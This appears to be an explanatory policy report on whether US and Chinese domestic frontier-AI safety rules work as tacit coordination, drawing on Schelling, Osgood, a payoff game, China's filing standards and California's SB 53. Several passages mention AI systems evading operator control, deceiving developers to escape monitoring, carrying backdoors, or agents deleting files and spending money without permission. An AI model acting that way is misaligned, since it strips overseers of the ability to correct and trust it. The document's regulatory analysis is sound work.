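# US and Chinese domestic AI safety rules as implicit coordination

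## When do two countries' own rules count as coordination?

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence systems, and each writes its own rules for the companies that develop them. No treaty between them limits these systems, but some of their domestic rules address the same dangers, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. The two sets of rules work as mutual restraint without an agreement if each government holds back its own developers partly because it sees the other doing so. If each acts purely for its own reasons, neither can use its rules to influence the other's, even if the rules look identical.

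Similar rules in two countries are not enough to show that either government is responding to the other, because officials who read the same research could write such rules independently. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and events in which operators lose control. In China, TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework that gives the most advanced systems their own tier. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, cites both as evidence of convergence, but also describes such measures as "emerging independently" in several capitals.

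### Frontier models and frontier risk

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, which developers set by training it on large amounts of data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because "highest capability" is hard to write into law, some legislators use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. The GCSP article finds a rough reference point of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in South Korea's rules, the TC260 Framework and a draft bill before the US Congress. As algorithms improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for.

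Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such models. The main concerns are help with mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The GCSP article adds mass persuasion to the list and describes loss of control as the most debated item and the hardest to define.

The two rivals share an interest in preventing these harms, since a pathogen that a terrorist designed with an American model would not stay in America. Yet safety work takes time and money, and a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to skimp on both. The problem is worse because even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, according to Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie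 Endowment for International Peace.

### Bargaining without talks

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how adversaries can settle on limits when they cannot or will not negotiate. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, defines tacit bargaining as "bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible" (Schelling, 1980). In his simplest case, the two sides have no conflicting interests. Two parachutists land in unfamiliar country with the same map and no radio, and must find each other. Each has to go where the other will expect him to go, knowing the other is reasoning the same way. When Schelling tried a map like this on eight people, seven chose the bridge. When he asked 41 people to name the same sum of money without conferring, twelve wrote $1,000,000, and all but three of the 41 chose a power of ten. His sample was small and, as he said, unscientific, but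 it shows fairly clearly that people converge on whatever stands out. Such a conspicuous solution is usually called a focal point.

If the parachutists dislike walking, their interests conflict, because each prefers a meeting place close to himself. But neither can make a counter-offer, so both still go to the bridge, and the one who landed farther from it walks farther. A tacit limit can therefore hold even if it treats the two sides unequally.

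Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in *Daedalus* in autumn 1960, applied the argument to the arms race. Arms control could take the form of "a proposal embodied in unilateral action", which one side keeps up for as long as the other does something comparable. His main example was the halt to nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a signed agreement. The United States had no right to inspect and could not be sure that the Soviet Union was complying. Schelling still counted the halt as arms control, because each side would probably have resumed testing if the other had.

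Thomas Schelling set conditions for restraint without a formal agreement, and they apply somewhat awkwardly to AI rules. Limits have to be simple and obvious, and differences of kind work better than differences of degree. He expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a halt to tests of certain sizes at certain altitudes, because the two sides would be unlikely to settle on the same sizes and altitudes. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations stands out as a round number, like those people tended to choose in his puzzle about naming the same sum of money without communicating, but it is still a point on a sliding scale. A rule against releasing any frontier model before testing whether it can help with biological weapons would fit his conditions better.

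The rival must also understand the purpose of the restraint. Countries can follow the letter of a treaty while doubting each other's motives. Without a treaty, Schelling wrote, "the spirit bears most of the burden", and governments convey the spirit badly, through press conferences, leaks and many competing voices. American readers may see only censorship in China's AI rules, the first of which, as Sheehan recounts, dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review says the task is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back.

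Restraint also depends on what each country knows about the other. Schelling imagined two powers that each feel secure so long as the enemy has less than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest number if they can count each other's missiles, but if neither can, both may build without limit for fear of falling behind. Evidence good enough to reassure the enemy may also reveal where to aim. AI has a version of this problem because, as Sheehan observes, working out how to test for a dangerous ability is in some areas close to working out how to build it.

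None of this requires trust. Schelling thought that two sides that openly admitted their distrust might understand their common interest better than two that pretended to trust each other.

### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, turned the same intuition into a procedure. He noticed that each hostile move in the Cold War drew a hostile reply, and inferred that a friendly move might draw a friendly one. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, gives his working definition of such a move as an activity that is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". He called the full strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction.

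Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, lists ten rules for drawing a rival into reciprocal steps. To protect itself, the side that goes first keeps its ability to retaliate, begins with small steps, spreads them over different fields, and takes larger ones only as the rival responds. To encourage a response, it announces each step beforehand, presents it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the rival to reciprocate without dictating how, because a precise demand sounds like a threat. It then carries out the step on schedule whatever the rival has promised, makes it as easy to verify as possible, and continues for a considerable time even if the rival does not reciprocate. In a passage from his 1962 book that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, Osgood compared the process to courtship, with each player watching the other's moves and sometimes leading,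 sometimes following.

Restraint under GRIT depends partly on how the rival responds. If the rival doesn't respond, the process continues, but the steps stay small. In 2018, Nicholas Wheeler pointed out that a rival who behaves well on small matters may still cheat when the stakes rise, and each successful round raises them. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, reports this problem in her study of the method. GRIT has also had little real-world testing. Osgood acknowledged that most experiments with it had taken place in psychology laboratories, and he counted one sustained trial between states, President Kennedy's initiatives of 1963.

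GRIT sets a demanding standard for AI rules. A government following it would announce a limit on its own developers, say that it hoped for a matching limit from the other country, and make compliance easy to check. A government that regulates its companies for domestic reasons has no reason to do any of this. But not all of the literature on unilateral steps requires an invitation to reciprocate. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 article, counts a decision within one nation not to test nuclear weapons as a unilateral initiative, whether or not any international agreement exists.

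### Five tests

Two rivals can arrive at similar restraint in three ways. In a formal agreement, they write down their obligations to each other. In implicit coordination, they write nothing down, but each holds back partly because it sees the other holding back or expects it to. In parallel independent action, each has sufficient reasons of its own and would hold back whatever the other did. Five tests help distinguish them.

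1. Shared danger: both countries' rules address the same harm from the same class of system. A rule on political content and a rule on pathogens do not restrain the same thing, so neither is an answer to the other.
2. Binding force: the rule obliges developers to do something, with a penalty or a withheld permission behind it. SB 53 is law, while the TC260 Framework is guidance.
3. Visibility: the rival can find out whether developers comply, which takes more than reading the text.
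4. Conditionality: each government's restraint depends on the other's, so that it would loosen, or at least stop growing, if the other side gave up.
5. Response: a breach by one side would draw a reaction from the other, and both know this in advance.

Similar rules that two countries adopt independently can pass the tests of shared danger, binding force and visibility. They fail the conditionality test, and usually the response test too, because a government that never relied on its rival's restraint loses nothing when that restraint ends.

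Two countries' rules count as coordination only if greater restraint by one makes greater restraint by the other more likely. This kind of conditionality is easy to confuse with reacting to a threat. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* attributes American limits on access to advanced models partly to the suspicion that Chinese entities would use the models against US infrastructure, and describes China as moving towards similar controls out of a parallel fear. In this account, each country's policy depends on the other's hostility rather than its restraint.

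This test is also the hardest to apply, because it asks what a government would have done if its rival had behaved differently. Official statements can falsely suggest coordination or conceal it. Schelling thought both superpowers might keep nuclear weapons out of a limited war, each because it expected the other to do so, even while both publicly denounced the idea that such a limit was possible. So the US and China could be coordinating even if neither government says so. Better evidence would be a record of officials considering the rival's rules before settling their own, or a change in one country's rules that followed a change in the other's, especially if domestic politics weighed against it.

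### A worked example

A small game shows why these conditions matter. Two governments each choose whether to restrain their developers or to race. The numbers are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for the government choosing the row. The same table applies to its rival with the roles swapped.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

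Mutual restraint is the best result for both. Restraint by one side alone is the worst result for that side, which falls behind and is exposed to the danger anyway. Let *p* be the probability that a government assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraining is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when

4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

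If each government thinks the other is equally likely to show restraint or to race, restraint has an expected value of 2 and racing 2.5. Both therefore race and end with 2 each, although both would have preferred mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each. Neither wants to take advantage of the other, but each is too unsure of the other to risk restraint.

Seeing a rival's rules can help a government a great deal in this game, but only if a rival that means to restrain itself is much more likely to issue them than one that means to race. Suppose American officials think China is equally likely to do either, and then learn of a new Chinese safety rule. If a China that meant to restrain itself would issue such a rule nine times in ten, and a China that meant to race would issue it for show six times in ten, their estimate of the chance that China means to restrain itself rises only to 60 percent,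 and they still race. If the racing China would issue it only two times in ten, the estimate rises to about 82 percent and restraint becomes the better choice. Starting from even odds, restraint is the better choice only if the rule is more than twice as likely to come from a restrained rival as from a racing one. A binding rule with a visible record of enforcement might meet that standard, but a guidance document that is easy to publish seldom will. China also needs to see evidence of American restraint, or it will race for the same reason.

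A small first step also lowers the threshold for restraint, because it gives little away. If restraining alone yields a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. This arithmetic supports Osgood's advice to begin with limited risks.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. This exceeds 4*p*, the expected value of restraint, for every possible *p*. Even a government certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, which gets it 5 rather than 4. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. In a single round, seeing the rival's rules therefore doesn't change a government's best choice.

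Repeated interaction can make restraint worthwhile. When players do not know which round will be the last, Axelrod (2000) explains, they have reason to cooperate through reciprocity, for example by starting with restraint and then copying the other's previous move. Suppose that a breach leads both sides to race from the next round on. The violator gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of each further round is above one third. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the violator gains 1 in both rounds before the losses begin, and the chance has to be above about 58 percent. Slow detection therefore weakens deterrence even when the response is certain. And if one round of racing could win a lasting lead, the rival may have no later round in which to punish the breach.

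Much of the disagreement about AI restraint is about whether the payoff in the lower left of the table is closer to 3 or 5. Officials who expect the first country with a much more powerful system to dominate the other will choose 5. Those who expect that a system built in a hurry might escape its makers' control will choose a lower number. The answer can also vary by safety measure. Testing a model before release delays it by a few weeks, while forgoing a large training run might mean losing the lead.

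### AI safety in parallel

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at Carnegie, argues that it should aim at "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep advancing the technology and would reduce its risks because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". This approach would not depend on binding agreements, though they would be a bonus. The two sides would exchange limited information on emerging threats and on ways to test for dangerous abilities, and each would learn how the other governs its developers.

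This fails the conditionality test by design. Sheehan warns against using the dialogue to bargain, with China offering more safety in return for looser American controls on chip exports, because a government that takes safety measures as a grudging concession will do them badly. In the game's terms, he is describing measures for which restraint is the better choice even when the rival races. If restraining alone were worth 3 instead of 0, restraint would beat racing at every value of *p*, and neither government would need to judge the other's intentions.

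Such measures can still lower the danger to both countries. Safer systems on either side mean fewer accidents that spill across borders. The measures can also change what each government believes about the other. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing of a rival's testing or guardrails will assume it has given up on safety in order to win. Contact between specialists can correct that assumption, because conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. He claims only that such contact provides data for predicting what a rival might do. But a government at 60 percent in the game above needs only a small increase to cross two thirds, and restraint that its rival adopted for purely domestic reasons can provide it.

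Because safety in parallel relies on self-interest, it covers only the precautions that each government would want anyway. It leaves out restrictions that are worth accepting only if the rival accepts them too. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

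## What does China require of its AI developers?

China regulates generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, mainly when a company offers it to the public. The main instrument is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued jointly by seven central government ministries and agencies and in effect since 15 August 2023. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Before launching a chatbot, a company must assess its safety and file it with the CAC, and most of the tests concern the content of the chatbot's answers. Newer Chinese instruments address frontier risk more directly but are less binding on developers.

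### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A company in Hangzhou can therefore train a language model of any size for its own research, or build a chatbot only for its staff or customers abroad, without filing anything under the Measures.

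This exemption leaves some frontier risks uncovered, because they can arise before launch. Someone can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a system that does research inside a company can escape its operators' control. The Measures also regulate services rather than models. A company that runs a chatbot, or sells access to its model through a programming interface, counts as a provider. The text does not mention open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, although Chinese developers release many.

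Article 17 becomes relevant when the company decides to open its chatbot to the public. It requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. That description easily fits a public chatbot that will discuss any topic. The algorithm registry is older than the Measures. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces it to a March 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts and videos a user sees. The CAC later adapted the registry to generative AI and now also requires a filing for the chatbot service itself.

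### The tests and pass marks

The Interim Measures contain no pass marks. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set the first detailed ones in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that called for providers to submit an assessment report when they filed. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the companies that have to meet the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

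The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and include a minimum number of questions on each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions on each | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
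| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The first group includes damage to the national image and calls to overthrow the socialist system, but also the promotion of terrorism, violence and pornography. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses how to distribute the rest.

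Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the company checks a sample, and it may not collect from that source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and then filters everything it intends to use. For the assessment, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be acceptable.

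The assessors then put at least 1,000 questions from the bank to the chatbot and judge the answers by hand. They run a second check of the same size with software. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the chatbot refuses to answer. The first contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more. The second contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

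The 90 percent pass mark is an average across all questions, which makes it a poor test for some dangers. If the question bank has the minimum 2,000 questions and only 20 of them concern trade secrets, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of those. A chatbot that leaked trade secrets in all ten answers would lose one percentage point. A regulator might tolerate that for trade secrets, but a chatbot that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would be dangerous however well it did on everything else.

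The 31 risks do not include help with making weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of control. In its 2024 document, TC260 did ask providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test to any of this. The 2025 national standard that grew out of that document has no equivalent passage in its requirements or its list of risks. It does require some ordinary security work that would help against misuse, such as regularly inspecting models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and monitoring for malicious inputs.

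The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are in principle free to ignore. But a company that wants to file has much less freedom, because the standard exists partly to support filing and registration. In its introduction to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts whether officials can enforce the more demanding provisions when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

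### Filing and launch

The Hangzhou company files through its provincial cyberspace office, and the process ends with the national CAC. If it had built its chatbot on another company's filed model, the local office would have registered the chatbot without a national filing. The 2024 technical document required companies building on someone else's model to use a filed one.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its regular notice of filed services. Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations grew by about 60 percent and filings by about 26 percent, which suggests much of the growth came from companies building on existing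 models. These figures do not count models or developers, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, about two a day. At that rate, filing looks like a routine procedure for consumer products, few of which can be frontier models.

Companies take the procedure seriously. In 2023 they held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, and several released major products after the Measures took effect. Officials also listened to companies. According to Singer and Sheehan, the CAC's April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final text requires only "effective measures" to improve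 accuracy.

### Duties after launch

Once the chatbot is online, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently. Under the Interim Measures, it has the legal responsibility of an online content producer. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the content to the authorities. It must also warn or cut off users who break the law with its service, and keep records of what they did. It must label generated images and video, protect users' data and handle complaints. If inspectors ask, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

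GB/T 45654-2025 adds that the company should have enough staff to monitor the service and arrange a new internal safety assessment after every important update. This partly covers a model that becomes more capable after filing, although the new assessment uses the same list of 31 risks.

Most of the penalties come from other statutes that the Interim Measures refer to. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, publicise their criticism or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The heaviest fines are in the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). An operator that fails to stop users from spreading prohibited information can be fined up to RMB 10 million (about US$1.4 million) in the worst cases, and regulators can also close its website or revoke its licence.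 A large AI company could easily pay the top fine, but losing the right to operate in China would hurt it far more.

### Rules that come closer to frontier risk

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), the new Article 20 first brought AI governance into one of China's fundamental national security laws. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that legislators added the article after some committee members, local governments and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid spread of AI.

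Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, monitoring risks more closely and strengthening security supervision. These are all tasks for the government, so a developer cannot break Article 20, and it carries no penalty.

The higher fines matter more to companies. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum for failing to protect a network rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million for everyone else. The law itself sets fines by how severe the consequences are, rather than strictly by type of operator, and its example for the highest band is a critical system that loses its main functions.

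China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents also apply to AI companies. The law has long required network operators to report incidents, and measures that the CAC issued in September 2025 set deadlines for doing so from 1 November (Morgan Lewis, 2025). After becoming aware of an incident, critical infrastructure operators have one hour to report it, central state bodies have two, and all other operators have four (DLA Piper, 2025). An ordinary AI company reports to the provincial CAC. In more serious cases, the provincial office must inform the national CAC within one hour, while for critical infrastructure the responsible department must do so within 30 minutes (Mayer Brown, 2025). A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment, according to Conventus Law.

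Lawyers disagree about which incidents trigger the reporting deadlines. The three firms that describe the deadlines all say they apply to incidents rated "relatively major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, or higher. But Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* argues that the text applies them to every cybersecurity incident, however small. A leak of more than a million people's personal information would count as relatively major. The highest level includes leaks of more than 100 million records and direct losses above RMB 100 million, according to CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025).

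This disagreement matters for loss of control. If an AI system breaks out of its test environment and leaks the personal data of two million people, its developer has four hours to report on either reading. If engineers stop the system before it does much damage, most of the firms would expect no report, but on the Latham & Watkins reading the developer must still report if the event counts as a cybersecurity incident. A regulator would most want to hear about near misses like this, since they show what the next system might do. A chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen falls outside the rules because it harms no network.

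The Chinese text closest to the concerns of American safety researchers is a policy on AI agents that the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. Agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks with less human direction than a chatbot needs. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at noticing, interrupting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

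The word "operational" suggests failures in everyday use, such as an agent that deletes files or spends money without permission, rather than an AI system that resists all human control. Both kinds of failure may call for some of the same safeguards, since a developer that can't stop a shopping agent is unlikely to be able to stop a more powerful system. But an instruction to "improve your ability to intervene" is hard to enforce without a measure of how good that ability has to be. Reuters calls the document a policy and mentions no penalty for ignoring it.

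By September 2026 China had begun to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network products and services to comply with mandatory standards, so an agent standard would be legally binding from the start. But the law's fines for breaching this duty cover only providers that install malicious programs, neglect known security defects or end maintenance early. A developer could fall short of an agent standard in other ways without being fined under that law.

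China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative programmes were vaguer. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, concluded in late 2025 that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, lists AI legislation on the State Council's 2026 agenda, though this may not mean a comprehensive law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a comprehensive law soon, but concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether one is needed. He also wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an existential risk. No such provision exists yet.

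### How binding each instrument is

The English names of these instruments are a poor guide to their legal force. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank highest. Ministries and agencies then issue rules to carry them out. Companies must follow mandatory national standards, but recommended standards bind them only to the extent that another rule or a regulator relies on them. Policy documents and guidance show companies what officials want and may later become rules.

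| Instrument | Legal force | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Law | CAC, telecoms regulator, police | Fines up to RMB 10 million; closure or loss of licence in some cases |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Departmental rule | CAC with the other issuing bodies | Penalties under other laws; otherwise warnings, correction orders or suspension |
| Incident reporting measures | Ministry-level rule under the Cybersecurity Law | CAC, with police involvement | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
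| Agent safety standard | Mandatory standard, still in draft | Not yet settled | None until adoption |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | CAC, through filing | No fine of its own; the filing is at risk |
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Policy document | CAC, economic planner, industry ministry | None reported |
| TC260 Framework | Guidance | Nobody | None |

China's strongest powers apply to networks and online content, but its explicit statements about loss of control come in a policy document and in guidance. The binding force of those statements is therefore uncertain, and an American official could not be sure what happens to a developer that ignores them.

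### Content control and its tools

Many observers conclude that the system is mainly a form of political control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects expert accounts of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that people close to the regulators take "safety" to mean security and control of information. He found little attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He says company laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance and find the existing rules burdensome.

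The test standard supports his view. Three quarters of the minimum questions in the main bank concern socialist core values or discrimination, and the list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords need only cover those two groups. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also observed in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

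China can also use its censorship tools to address other dangers, and has begun to do so. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that officials designed the early rules to control information, but point out that running the registry taught regulators what to ask AI companies and which interventions were technically feasible. An official who can require a developer to test a model for forbidden speech before launch could ask for a test of its hacking ability in much the same way.

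State-backed testers already know how to run such a test. CAICT evaluated 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and AI Safety in China summarises the results. Testers without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one controllable. These findings are serious, and anyone can download the models, but the findings came from a think tank's research, not from an assessment the models had to pass before release. In the same report, CAICT gave loss of control of very advanced AI only a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term.

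The reply is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and agents that misbehave in use, which Chinese officials already see as threats to order and infrastructure. It is weak for biological weapons, which appear in TC260's 2024 document but not in the standard that followed it. If the agent standard sets pass marks for stopping a misbehaving agent, as GB/T 45654-2025 does for refusing a forbidden question, Chinese developers will face a binding test for one form of loss of control.

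## What do US federal and state rules require of frontier developers?

In the United States, the binding safety duties on frontier developers come from state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the three statutes share much of their wording. A large developer must publish a plan for controlling those risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Unlike in China, no official has to accept a filing about a model before the public can use it. The federal government tests some models before release, but only with the developer's agreement, and since 2025 it has tried to displace state AI laws that it considers burdensome.

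### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It was set to take effect on 1 January 2026, and DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

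The law uses two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company can pass the threshold by training an existing model further. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

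It is hard to say how many models this covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models were above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computation they use. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the thresholds every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

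SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
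- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item doesn't cover an attack in which a hacker closely directs the model, because the hacker is providing human oversight. The definition also excludes information already public in similar form and any lawful activity of the federal government.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The law therefore applies to some dangers that arise before a product launch.

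California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves, and the state sets no safety standard of its own. If a company's framework promises not to release a model that could help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards work, releasing one without them breaks the law. A company that promises less has fewer legal obligations, and it may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature's findings acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made those promises enforceable and required any large competitor without a framework to publish one.

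An earlier bill, SB 1047, went much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS finds that none of the newer state bills it examined revived the shutdown requirement, and that the more demanding proposals generally failed while those close to industry practice became law.

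### What counts as an incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires developers to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the best model in the country without the developer having to report it under SB 53. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but only after the harm has occurred.

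Only one part of the definition clearly covers near misses. Developers must report when a model deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. This applies even if nobody was hurt, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk was materially higher.

The public sees little of this. California's public records law does not cover incident reports or the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents.

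SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and may not retaliate if they do. If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

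Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller companies with frontier models must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds and definitions almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

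New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the statement doesn't cover the model's safety.

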